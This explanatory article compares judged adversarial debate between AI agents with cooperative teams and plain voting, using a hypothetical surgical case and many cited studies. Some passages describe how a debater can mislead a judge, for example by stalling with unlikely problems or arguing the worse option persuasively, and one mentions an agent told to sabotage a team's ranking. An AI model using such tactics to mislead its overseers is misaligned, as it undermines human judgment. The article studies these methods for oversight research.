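# Adversarial debate between AI agents for high-stakes decisions, compared with cooperative multi-agent systems

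## What adversarial debate between AI agents is and how it differs from teamwork

In adversarial debate between AI agents, the agents argue for opposing answers, or one attacks another's answer, and a separate judge reads the arguments and decides. An agent here is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that acts or speaks over several steps and has a role, instructions and sometimes tools such as a search engine. The judge may be a person, another model or a panel. In most systems with several agents, the agents instead divide a task or pool their views and settle on one answer together. Debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers have since tried it on medical, legal and financial questions, where mistakes can be serious and someone is accountable for them.

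### One patient, three designs

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man arrives at a hospital at night with a blocked small bowel, and the surgeon on duty must decide whether to operate now or wait a day. His blood lactate is high, which can mean that part of the bowel is losing its blood supply. If so, delay would be dangerous. But many blockages of this kind clear without surgery, and he took a blood thinner this morning, so operating tonight carries a higher risk of bleeding than operating tomorrow. The scan is ambiguous. A second blood test, recorded deep in the nursing notes, shows that the lactate has not fallen after four hours of fluids by drip. The surgeon wants a recommendation from a group of AI agents, which the hospital can set up in several ways.

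In a cooperating team, a coordinating agent splits the work. One agent reads the scan, another the blood tests, and another the drug chart, and each sends a short report to the coordinator, which writes the recommendation. They all have the same goal of helping the surgeon choose well. Each specialist sees its own part of the file, and the coordinator sees only the reports. If the blood-test agent writes "lactate high, probably dehydration", the coordinator has little reason to question that line, and no agent has the job of questioning it. The hospital keeps the reports and a summary, but if the recommendation treats dehydration as a finding, the surgeon would have to go back through the reports to notice that it was a guess.

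In a peer discussion, three copies of one model each receive the whole file and answer alone. For example, two might choose waiting and one surgery. Each then reads the other two answers and writes a new one, and after another round the majority answer becomes the recommendation. The agents share a goal, they all see everything, and nobody outside the group decides. The record contains every version of every answer and the final count. If the dissenter switches in the second round, the vote is unanimous, but someone reading the record may not be able to tell whether the dissenter met a better argument or conformed, meaning that it adopted its peers' answer because they held it and not because of their reasons.

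For a debate, the hospital assigns "operate now" to one debater and "wait a day" to the other. Both read the full file and have instructions to convince the judge. They write opening statements at the same time, read each other's, and reply for a fixed number of turns. The first debater cites the lactate, and the second answers that dehydration raises lactate too. The first then has a strong reason to search the file for a rebuttal, and may cite the second blood test. The surgeon, as judge, reads the exchange, picks an answer and states how sure she is. She may see the whole file or only the passages that the debaters quote. The debate produces a transcript in which an opponent had every reason to object to each claim, followed by her verdict. The drawback is that one of the debaters is probably arguing for the worse option, with instructions to make it sound like the better one.

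In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates of almost exactly this form, with three turns per debater and at most 100 words a turn. They prepared every debate in both speaking orders to cancel out any advantage from the order. In other debates, the agents have no assigned sides. One agent proposes an answer, and another, called the critic, says whether and why it is wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let their critic agree as well as disagree, so neither agent had to defend a position it would not have picked.

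### Incentives and a separate judge

Any of these designs could produce a transcript full of sharp disagreement, because tone depends on a line or two of instructions. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured the effect of such instructions. Committees of two or three agents discussed 50 questions of political and social opinion, with an instruction at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The agents ran on models from the GPT-5.6 family, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Under friendly instructions, they reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies, depending on the committee, and under hostile ones in roughly 10 to 19 percent. Yet in more than 90 percent of comparisons, an agent finished with the option it had chosen before the discussion. Heated language was therefore a poor sign that an agent's position was under real pressure. The experiment did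 not measure accuracy, because opinion questions have no correct answer and the committees had no judge.

Agents' incentives determine what counts as success. In the standard debate, a debater succeeds when the judge picks its answer, so the contest is zero-sum, with one side's gain exactly equal to the other's loss. In a peer discussion, agents succeed by reaching a common answer. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared these incentives on a single task: finding mistakes in GPT-4's answers. They also built a design that keeps the opposed sides and the judge but tells the debaters to look for the truth together, by supplying evidence the other missed and conceding correct points.

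The scores ran from 0 to 100 on a measure that puts more weight on catching errors than on avoiding false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as debaters, the truth-seeking pair averaged 83.5 over ten runs and the competing pair 62.1. Agents seeking consensus averaged 82.1, and GPT-4o-mini working alone averaged 81.0. The truth-seeking prompts also contained some extra checks, but a large gap remained when Chen and colleagues removed them. So with the same sides and the same kind of judge, giving the debaters a competitive goal instead of a truth-seeking one lowered the score by about 20 points. However, the models are far weaker than those of late 2026, one of the debating models was also the judge, and the incentive was only wording in a prompt, which is much weaker than a reward in training. The result is a reason for caution about telling agents to win, but it doesn't show that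 every form of debate performs poorly.

The design also shows that the judge and the incentive are separate choices. The judge is there to stop the debaters from settling the matter between themselves. Agents built on language models typically agree too early when arguing and evaluating are not separated, according to *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), which describes a system for questions where new information can overturn a conclusion. In the hospital, two agents that must agree on a recommendation can finish when one concedes, but a surgeon who only judges can ignore a concession she finds unconvincing.

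### Two origins of the word "debate"

Research papers use "debate" for both the contest before a judge and the discussion among peers. The two uses come from different problems.

Developers often train an AI system by having people rate its output, but this fails when the output is too complicated for people to rate. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training agents against each other instead. Two agents state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

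In their example of choosing a holiday, one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali looks better until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument to a claim she can assess, without having to survey every destination.

Language models in 2018 could not carry on such an argument, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and each committed to a digit, the honest one to the correct digit and the other to a wrong one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels, while the honest program won 88.9 percent of the time when the debaters chose the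 six pixels. This result is encouraging for the basic idea, but an argument about a patient, unlike a pixel, can be false or misleadingly phrased.

Later versions often omit two features of the original proposal. First, the debaters could choose what to argue for, and could even choose the same answer, so the rules didn't force any debater to lie. Second, debate was a training method, and after training an agent could answer the question directly without debating. A hospital that stages a debate over one patient is instead using debate to make a decision, usually with models that haven't been trained to debate.

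*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether debate could reduce models' arithmetic and factual errors. Several copies of GPT-3.5 answered the same question, saw each other's answers, and then updated their own. There was no judge and no winner. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was 67 percent accurate, a majority vote among agents that never communicated reached 69 percent, and three agents debating for two rounds reached 82 percent. On school mathematics, the single agent scored 77 percent, the majority vote 81 percent, and debate 85 percent. Each test had only a hundred problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

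Du and colleagues named the 2018 proposal as the closest earlier work to their own and noted that its debates end with a human assessment. They also acknowledged that their own agents were rather agreeable and sometimes converged on a wrong answer, which they confidently affirmed. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer discussions and better final answers.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) mentions "multi-agent deliberation" as a separate name for the second line of work, but the older label has persisted. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of "multi-agent debate" and found no widely accepted definition of the term. Among the 151 designs in those studies, the group of agents made the final decision in 52.3 percent and a judge did in 39.1 percent. *Debate-based Cooperation*, a design catalogue from Australia's national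 science agency, CSIRO, classifies debate as a form of cooperation and describes agents that adjust their views until they reach a consensus.

Researchers disagree about which systems count as adversarial. In 2023 Liang and colleagues published a system in which agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the exchange. CSIRO lists it as an example of cooperation, Elasky and colleagues group it with round-robin discussions that end in a majority vote, and Chen and colleagues class it as competitive. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), Li, Duan and colleagues use it as their only example of adversarial debate, and they found that collaborative methods consistently beat adversarial ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the tit-for-tat method averaged 38.2 percent correct on seven text-only test sets, against 53.9 for the method of Du and colleagues and 51.0 for a single direct answer. These results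 are evidence against one method on small models, but they don't show how two well-prepared debaters would do before a capable judge.

### Two borrowed ideas

Debate systems borrow from two older parts of computer science. One is the argumentation framework, a graph in which the points are arguments and the arrows are attacks, with a rule for computing which arguments stand. In the hospital case, the first argument is "the lactate is high, so operate". A second, "dehydration explains the lactate", attacks the first, and a third, "four hours of fluids did not bring it down", attacks the second. Nothing attacks the third argument, so it defeats the second, and the first stands again. This is appealing for serious decisions because a surgeon could remove an argument she rejects and recompute the verdict.

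The other idea is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks learn by competing. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. Irving and colleagues cited GANs as a success of competitive training and hoped that debate could borrow methods from that field. The comparison is loose, since a judge of arguments usually has nothing equivalent to the real photographs to check against.

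### Transparency and calibration

Advocates of debate make two promises that matter to the surgeon, and one is transparency. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) describes a simulated juvenile court, in which a prosecutor, a defence and a judge speak over seven turns, as a "fully auditable" process for high-stakes decisions. CSIRO claims much the same benefit for agents that cooperate, so any advantage specific to debate would have to come from the objections and the answers to them, rather than from having a written record. The transcript may also be an incomplete account of the decision. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, each debater wrote private reasoning first, and the judge saw only the argument that followed.

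The other promise is better calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If a system gives 80 percent confidence on a hundred recommendations, about eighty of them should be correct. Checking this takes many cases, so a single patient can't show whether a system is well calibrated. Agreement among agents is a poor substitute for that check. When Du and colleagues asked agents how confident they were, the agents reported high confidence in each of their conflicting answers. Carro and colleagues asked their human judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after each debate, and the very confident judgments after a debate were the more reliable ones. This doesn't show that the judges were well calibrated, because people who say 90 could be right more often than people who say 60 and still be right only 70 percent of the time.

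Testing whether either benefit comes from the opponent requires a comparison without one. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one agent argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides after hearing only that side, sometimes with a chance to ask questions. In the hospital, a single agent would argue for operating tonight. Carro and colleagues tested both arrangements on people choosing between two statements about unfamiliar technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 making the arguments. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after. Because the debate group started lower, the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores is a more cautious measure of debate's advantage than the debate group's sixteen-point rise.

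Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak baseline for debate, because a consultant told to defend a wrong answer may do nothing but mislead. Elasky and colleagues therefore used open consultancy, in which the agent argues for its own answer. If debate beats this version, the improvement comes from the critic rather than from forcing the consultant to argue for something false.

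## Deciding between opposing agents, a cooperating team and a plain vote

A hospital with several agents can put the same question to each one separately and take the majority answer. This plain vote is fast and uses little computation, and letting the agents talk to each other often fails to improve on it. Most of the experiments behind that finding tested discussion among peers, so they are only indirect evidence about debate before a separate judge.

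### The arithmetic of voting

If three agents are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), where the 3 is there because any of the three could be the one that errs. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time, or 83.7 percent with five such agents. But if the three agents always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70 percent of the time, the same as one agent. If they behave as a single agent on half the cases and independently on the rest, the vote is right about 74 percent of the time.

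Copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, because each copy samples its own answer but all of them have the same chance of being right on a given question. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer each of 1,000 exam questions 20 times, then sorted the questions by how often it succeeded. The model was right 94.4 percent of the time on the easy questions, 53.0 percent on the medium ones and 8.4 percent on the hard ones. On the hard questions, extra copies would mostly add wrong answers. If three copies all wrongly attribute the patient's high lactate to dehydration, the surgeon gets a unanimous recommendation that contains no more information than a single answer.

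When there are more than two options, an agent can be right less than half the time and still be useful. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that a large enough group of independent agents will almost certainly vote for the correct answer if each agent is more likely to choose it than any other option. The group may have to be very large. Their general bound applies only when the number of agents exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of options and Δ is the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of ten percentage points, that means more than 400 agents. Choi and colleagues analyze groups of realistic size separately.

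### How agents go wrong together

Discussion could correct a shared error if one agent noticed something the others missed, but it could also spread one agent's error to the rest. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studied both effects in teams of ten identical agents, using three small models and two hard tests: school word problems with awkwardly large numbers, and exam questions in subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. In the first round, each agent answered alone. In the second and third rounds, it read the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning, then kept or changed its own answer. The most common final answer became the team's answer, and there was no judge.

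Two control groups isolated the effect of the peers' reasoning. In one, the ten agents received the same request to reconsider but saw only their own previous answers. In the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. Both groups also voted at the end. The table shows the percentage of problems each arrangement got right and the number of tokens it used per problem. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by them.

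| Test | Model | One agent, one answer | Ten revising alone | Ten reading unrelated reasoning | Ten in discussion | Tokens, revising alone | Tokens, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 5,396 | 18,240 |
| Word problems | Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 | 10,707 | 23,816 |
| Word problems | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 5,335 | 17,809 |
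| Exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 | 6,170 | 17,401 |
| Exam questions | Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 12,831 | 28,631 |
| Exam questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 7,009 | 18,723 |

On the word problems, discussion more than doubled Qwen's score compared with a single answer. But agents that revised alone or read about other problems scored slightly higher than those that discussed, so the improvement must have come from answering again and voting rather than from the discussion. Discussion scored below revising alone in all six rows. For Qwen and Ministral, it was significantly worse than the better of the two controls, while the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

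Conformity accounts for part of the loss. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopted their peers' majority answer up to 85.5 percent of the time, with the highest rate for Qwen on the exam questions. This figure probably overstates the peer pressure, because on average 87.2 percent of those agents already agreed before reading their peers' answers, and the count seems to include agents that kept the answer they already had. The final rounds are better evidence of conformity. After discussion, 90.1 percent of the Qwen agents agreed on an answer, compared with 81.7 percent after solitary revision, and the discussing teams were right less often. On the word problems, showing each agent two peers instead of nine lowered the adoption rate only from 73.4 to 69.4 percent.

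Ministral failed on the word problems in a different way. Its agents abandoned correct answers 70 percent of the time after reading their peers, and their final answers were more scattered than when they worked alone. At least one agent finished with the correct answer on 53.0 percent of the problems, but the vote picked it on only 20.7 percent, a gap of 32.3 points. This gap doesn't prove that discussion is harmful, since ten agents choosing among a few options will often include one that is right. On the exam questions, the gap was wider for agents that worked alone. Stronger evidence comes from 100 cases that Ministral's agents solved when revising alone but failed when discussing. In 96 of them, at least one agent was right before the discussion started, and in 56 most of the agents were, so a vote after the first round would have settled those 56 correctly.

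Discussion also made the agents' stated confidence less informative. Confidence was far too high everywhere. After discussing the word problems, Ministral's agents reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 but were right only 14.4 percent of the time. Inflated confidence could still be useful to someone acting on an answer if correct agents were noticeably more confident than wrong ones. But this difference was smaller after discussion than after revising alone for all three models on both tests. On the exam questions, for example, Qwen's correct agents were 4.2 points more confident than its wrong agents after revising alone, but only 1.4 points after discussion.

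By the paper's count, discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision to produce these results, and almost all of the extra tokens went to reading peers' reasoning. Even ten solitary agents may be more than the task needs. A single Qwen agent told to work carefully and verify its answer scored 66.7 percent on the exam questions using 619 tokens, while the discussion scored 60.7 percent using 17,401.

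Models of this size are weak by the standards of late 2026, and Bertalanič and Fortuna tried only one team size and one wording of the request. In their small trial with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the adoption rate rose to 95.4 percent and discussion again scored below solitary revision (58.6 versus 63.0 percent), so size alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. They suspect that adversarial roles would make matters worse, because agents would attack correct answers too, but they didn't test this.

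### Why talking may add nothing to a vote

Choi and colleagues also studied peer discussion, comparing discussion among five agents with a vote on their first answers. Averaged over seven tests, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 72 percent, the vote 77 percent and the best of nine discussion formats 74 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62, 72 and 70 percent. On arithmetic, the Qwen vote scored 99 percent and the discussions between 43 and 84 percent, the reverse of what Du and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5. Discussion did slightly better in some cases, such as professional medicine questions, where Qwen agents with roles like doctor and psychologist scored up to 84.2 percent, against 82.4 percent for a vote. But Llama agents without roles did slightly better on those questions by voting.

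To explain the general pattern, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 7 on the correct answer and 3 on a wrong one gives the correct answer 70 percent of the time. (Formally, the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about probabilities.) In each round, the agent takes the group's latest answers and adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it.

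Suppose the agent sees five answers, its own included, and each is correct with probability 0.7. On average 3.5 of them are correct, so its new belief in the correct answer averages (7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5), which is still 0.7. If all five are correct, its belief rises to 12/15, or 80 percent. If only two are correct, it falls to 9/15, or 60 percent. These movements cancel out on average, however many rounds follow. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but has no tendency to grow.

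Discussion can make a group's vote less accurate even when each agent stays as accurate as before. For example, if three agents are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. If a discussion then leads them all to the same answer, and each is still right 70 percent of the time, the vote is also right only 70 percent of the time.

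The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Beliefs have to behave like these weights, and each agent's belief has to equal the average belief of the agents it sees, as it does at the start when identical agents all see each other. The most important assumption for high-stakes decisions is that agents count their peers' answers and ignore their reasons. An agent that has found the second lactate result in the nursing notes then gets one vote, the same as an agent that guessed. Only experiments can show whether real agents behave this way. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that these small models made little use of each other's reasoning.

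Discussion can beat a vote only if something favours correct answers over wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues let every agent that reached the correct answer keep it permanently, the Qwen average rose from 71 to 83 percent after five rounds, but this method requires knowing the answer in advance. Their practical substitutes nudged agents towards the previous round's majority and scored about 76 percent after two rounds, no better than the plain vote. A judge who can check the evidence might favour correct answers. The theorem doesn't cover such a judge, because the judge weighs the agents' arguments from outside the group and can side with one agent against four.

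### When interaction has beaten a vote

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier studies tested bad rules for discussion, and their own experiments did include a judge. Their argument depends on using two different models. They checked which mistakes in GPT-4's answers various pairs of models missed, and calculated that perfectly combining two models would remove 18 to 77 percent of the better model's errors. Copies of one model usually gain less from being combined.

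Their truth-seeking pair achieved some of this potential. In one set of runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, it scored 86.3 on their error-finding measure, while a vote between the two models scored 81.5. The vote still scored only about 82 with more answers from both models, up to 28 in all. The truth-seeking pair also beat a vote among 14 answers from either model alone when each method used roughly 14,700 tokens. One likely reason is that the system checks debaters' quotations against the source text, which gives the judge a basis for preferring one argument that is not available in a vote.

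The choice of partner also mattered. When Chen and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with the much weaker Mistral Small, the truth-seeking pair averaged 79.4 over ten runs, compared with 81.0 for GPT-4o-mini alone. The pair averaged 76.9 when seeking consensus and 42.9 when competing. These experiments therefore support using a judge and having comparable models exchange evidence.

Wunderlich and colleagues made the most systematic comparison under equal limits on computing time. They tested peer discussion and other cooperative methods, none of which had opposed sides. They allowed each method up to about 20 times the estimated computing time of a single reasoned answer from Llama 3.1 70B. Single answers were right 64.3 percent of the time on their 1,000 exam questions. The best vote among repeated answers scored 68.7 percent, and the best discussion, with four agents and two rounds, scored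 70.0 percent. Mixture-of-agents, in which several agents write answers, the next layer of agents combines and rewrites them, and a final agent produces the result, did best with 71.4 percent.

The advantage of discussion over voting is small next to the uncertainty of about three points on each score, and these are the best results from many configurations. Some of the practical findings are clearer:

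- On a budget of up to three times the cost of a single answer, a plain vote was the best choice.
- Adding agents to a discussion helped more reliably than adding rounds.
- Extra computing raised scores by 9.0 points on hard questions and 2.2 points on easy ones.
- No arrangement of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 53 percent, so a single answer from the larger model beat every team of the smaller one.

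Wunderlich and colleagues also found that one agent repeatedly revising its own answer did worse than one that answered once. Solitary revision had good results in *The Cost of Consensus*, but there ten agents revised separately and then voted, and the vote probably accounts for much of their success. The equal-budget comparison included no reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the ranking could change with current ones.

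### Teams and their best member

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a mixed team does better than its strongest member would alone. Four models with no assigned roles worked as a cooperating team, talking for four rounds and then voting. The team's members varied by test, and the models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Pappu and colleagues report that teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent below their expert across five standard tests, counting as the expert whichever member got each question right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions from many fields, the team scored 28 percent, while at least one member was right on 47.5 percent of questions, which gives the relative shortfall of 41.1 percent. A hospital could not choose its agents this way, because it would have to know which one was right. The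 best single model scored 29 percent, about the same as the team. On three other tests the team was also within two points of its best member, and it was far behind only on competition mathematics, where it scored 63 percent against 73.5 percent.

These teams did better by talking than by voting on independent answers, and on Humanity's Last Exam the vote scored only 14 percent. Choi and colleagues found the opposite with identical agents. An equal vote lets three weak models overrule a strong one, but in a discussion the strong one can sometimes persuade them. Even so, on most of these tests a user could have done about as well by asking the best model alone, for a fraction of the cost.

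The evidence that teams waste expertise is stronger in a second set of experiments, where Pappu and colleagues controlled which agents had expert information. In one task, agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one agent received NASA's reasoning about each item. Across three such tasks, the team's ranking error was 56 to 99 percent larger than the informed agent's own. When the team was told who the expert was, its error was still 59 to 82 percent larger. Transcripts showed that teams lost accuracy by compromising. For example, the expert would explain that a heater was of little use because spacesuits already control temperature, and another agent would thank it and propose moving the heater to the middle of the list. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert.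 Larger teams also did worse.

The one benefit of compromise was that an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage, probably because the others diluted its view too. In the hospital, though, the agent that has read the nursing notes is the expert, and the whole team could agree to wait six hours and look again without anyone addressing the fact that the fluids haven't lowered the lactate.

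### A critic inside a cooperating team

Software developers have tried to get the benefit of disagreement without setting up a contest. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a team of three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A main agent writes a program, a reviewer lists its faults, and a critic checks the review for false alarms and missed faults. No agent may edit the program until the reviewer and critic agree or have exchanged views five times. The main agent then revises it, and the process can repeat. Despite its name, the design is cooperative, because all three agents share the goal of a working program and none is assigned a position to defend.

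On 105 programming problems, the team solved 87 percent, compared with 77 percent for the main agent alone. Adding one reviewer without a critic didn't change the score, and adding two reviewers who worked separately lowered it to 75 percent. A five-agent system, in which three reviewers reported to a fourth and never spoke to each other, solved 82 percent. On this test, having a critic question the review improved the score more than adding reviewers did.

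The same design at first did worse than a lone reviewer on a different task, commenting on 100 real code changes. Its comments matched those of human reviewers with an F1 score of 0.457, against 0.495 for the lone reviewer (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed faults and false ones). In one case the critic found a real bug but gave in when the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. They changed the instructions so that the critic had to agree, disagree and cite specific code, or raise a concern that it could not tie to contradicting code. The reviewer also had to cite code to keep or drop a disputed point. The score rose to 0.533, the best of the methods they compared. However, they had worked out the new instructions from failures on the same task, so the gain might be smaller on new code changes.

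The team fixed 75.2 percent of 500 real software faults, compared with 71.6 percent for the main agent alone, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one example that Qiu and Gill examined, the critic helped the main agent look beyond the symptom and find the underlying cause. In another, the reviewer speculated about an unlikely use of the program, the critic did not challenge the concern, and the main agent made an unnecessary change that broke a working solution. Qiu and Gill recommend the method for complex programs and advise against it for simple or narrowly defined repairs.

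A hospital could adopt the citation rule in any of its designs. An agent that says dehydration explains the lactate would have to quote the entry in the file that supports it, and an agent that disagrees would have to quote an entry that doesn't fit that explanation.

### Choosing for a particular decision

Holding a debate only when the answer is in doubt limits the computation it uses. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested this with adversarial debate about whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or is unrelated to it. A Gemini 2.5 Flash agent first estimated the probability of each label. If the highest probability fell below a threshold, two more Flash agents debated the two most likely labels over four turns, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro judged.

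Debating all 2,407 pairs of statements gave an average F1 score across the three labels of 0.561, almost the same as the first agent's 0.562 without debate. Debating only the 332 least certain pairs, or 14 percent, gave 0.585. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 0.578, so most of the benefit was available without debate. The advantage is also fragile because it depends heavily on 42 examples of the rarest label. On a score that gives common labels more weight, a single Flash agent told to reason step by step scored higher than the selective debate, at 0.684 against 0.672. Still, the experiment suggests that debating clear cases can undo correct answers as well as waste money.

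Selecting cases this way requires a usable sign of doubt. An agent's stated confidence may not provide one, since about 80 percent or more of the first-round confidence ratings that Bertalanič and Fortuna collected were exactly 100. Another possible sign is disagreement between independent answers. The truth-seeking system of Chen and colleagues uses it, and skips the exchange whenever both models start with the same answer.

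For routine questions with a short answer, the evidence favours one strong model, or a vote among several answers if the budget allows. A vote takes hardly longer than a single reply because the answers can be produced at the same time. Voting suits cases where the agents are likely to make different errors, and different models are a better choice than copies of one model if they are about equally good. If one model is clearly the best, a vote that includes weaker models may be less accurate than that model alone.

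A cooperating team makes sense when the file is too long for one agent or parts of the work need different tools. The agents then have something to tell each other. Qian found that instructing an agent to disagree was a poor substitute for this. When one agent was privately told to oppose whatever it was replying to, the other changed its chosen option in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the instructions. Qian recommends giving agents different information, environments or tools, but this remains untested. Adding a critic is worthwhile if the critic can point to evidence and the team can still change the result.

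A judged debate is most justified when two options are both plausible, a mistake would do serious harm, and someone accountable must make the decision anyway. The judge must be able to check what the debaters cite, and the critic must be better at the task than the judge. Delay also matters, because each turn must wait for the previous one and a human judge needs time to read. With two debaters, three turns each and 100 words a turn, the surgeon would have at most 600 words to read, which would take two to three minutes. She has time to do that for a decision about an operation, but not for every line of a drug chart.

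The hospital might therefore collect independent answers first and call a debate when they conflict. But agreement would be a poor reason to skip the debate before an irreversible decision such as surgery, because three copies of a model can all mistake a failing bowel for dehydration. An opponent assigned to find contrary evidence would be most useful in that case.

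## Setting the positions, rewards and rounds

A hospital that decides to hold a debate must set rules for which answer each debater defends, what counts as winning, when each side speaks, and what each side may see and quote. Irving and colleagues proposed a first set of rules in 2018 and gave reasons to think that an honest debater would win under them. Later work has mostly tested those reasons or revised the rules where they fail.

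### The debate game

The original game has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and decides which agent wins.
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, which makes the game zero-sum.

Irving and colleagues describe the central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as empirical, meaning that it may hold in some settings and not in others. Where it holds, they hope the game settles into a Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither agent could do better by changing its strategy alone) where both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

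A judge with little time could settle a very large argument if the rules made the agents narrow it to one claim that is easy to check. Suppose an agent claims that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are really 172. So that the judge doesn't have to test a thousand numbers, the rules make the agent say how many of its primes are in the lower half of the range, up to 512. The true figure is 97, which leaves 75 for the upper half. If the agent says 97, it is committed to 76 in the upper half, which is false. The opponent points to the false half, the agent has to split that half in two, and so on. After ten splits a single number is in dispute, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of about a million numbers would take twenty splits.

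The judge has followed only one branch of the argument. This is reasonable if the opponent is good at finding the weakest branch, because a claim that survives there would probably survive elsewhere. Following a single branch also explains some rules that would be odd in a human conversation. An agent loses if it abandons its answer for a better one, because the change concedes that the opponent's objection was sound. The debate also continues until one agent has nothing more to say, even if the judge felt sure much earlier. In the holiday example, the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport.

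Irving and colleagues describe the advantage using computational complexity, which sorts problems by the work needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer questions in the class P on its own. If one agent supplies solutions for it to check, it can answer those in NP. If a second agent opposes the first, the judge should accept a claim q if the first agent has a statement x that holds up against every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Further turns add more of these alternating steps. If the number of turns can grow with the question's length and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is far larger than NP. Real agents don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes,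 so the theorem is only an analogy for a debate about a patient.

### When telling the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, tested the central claim in a simplified game and found that the wrong answer can win even when debaters can only reveal true facts. Each debater reveals one fact per turn. The judge updates her belief correctly after each fact but hears only a limited number. A debater scores well if the judge's final belief is close to its own answer and far from its opponent's.

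Suppose that waiting is safe for the patient only if four findings are all reassuring, and that they all are. Before the debate, the judge thinks each finding is as likely to be alarming as reassuring, so she puts the chance that waiting is safe at 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. Each finding that the debater for waiting reveals doubles this figure, to 12.5, 25, 50 and then 100 percent. The debater for surgery has no alarming finding to reveal, so it fills its turns with irrelevant facts. If each side has two turns, the judge finishes at 25 percent and the debater for surgery wins, even though waiting is safe. With three turns each, the debaters tie, and with four, the debater for waiting wins.

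If one of the four findings were alarming, the debater for surgery could win by revealing it in a single turn. The lie "all four are reassuring" is therefore easy to refute, but refuting the lie "at least one is alarming" takes four facts. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins in their game if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts. With one turn fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible.

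A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem, such as the scan belonging to another patient. The honest side must then spend one or more turns explaining why there is no problem. If the judge loses patience before the explanation is finished, she is left with her first impression.

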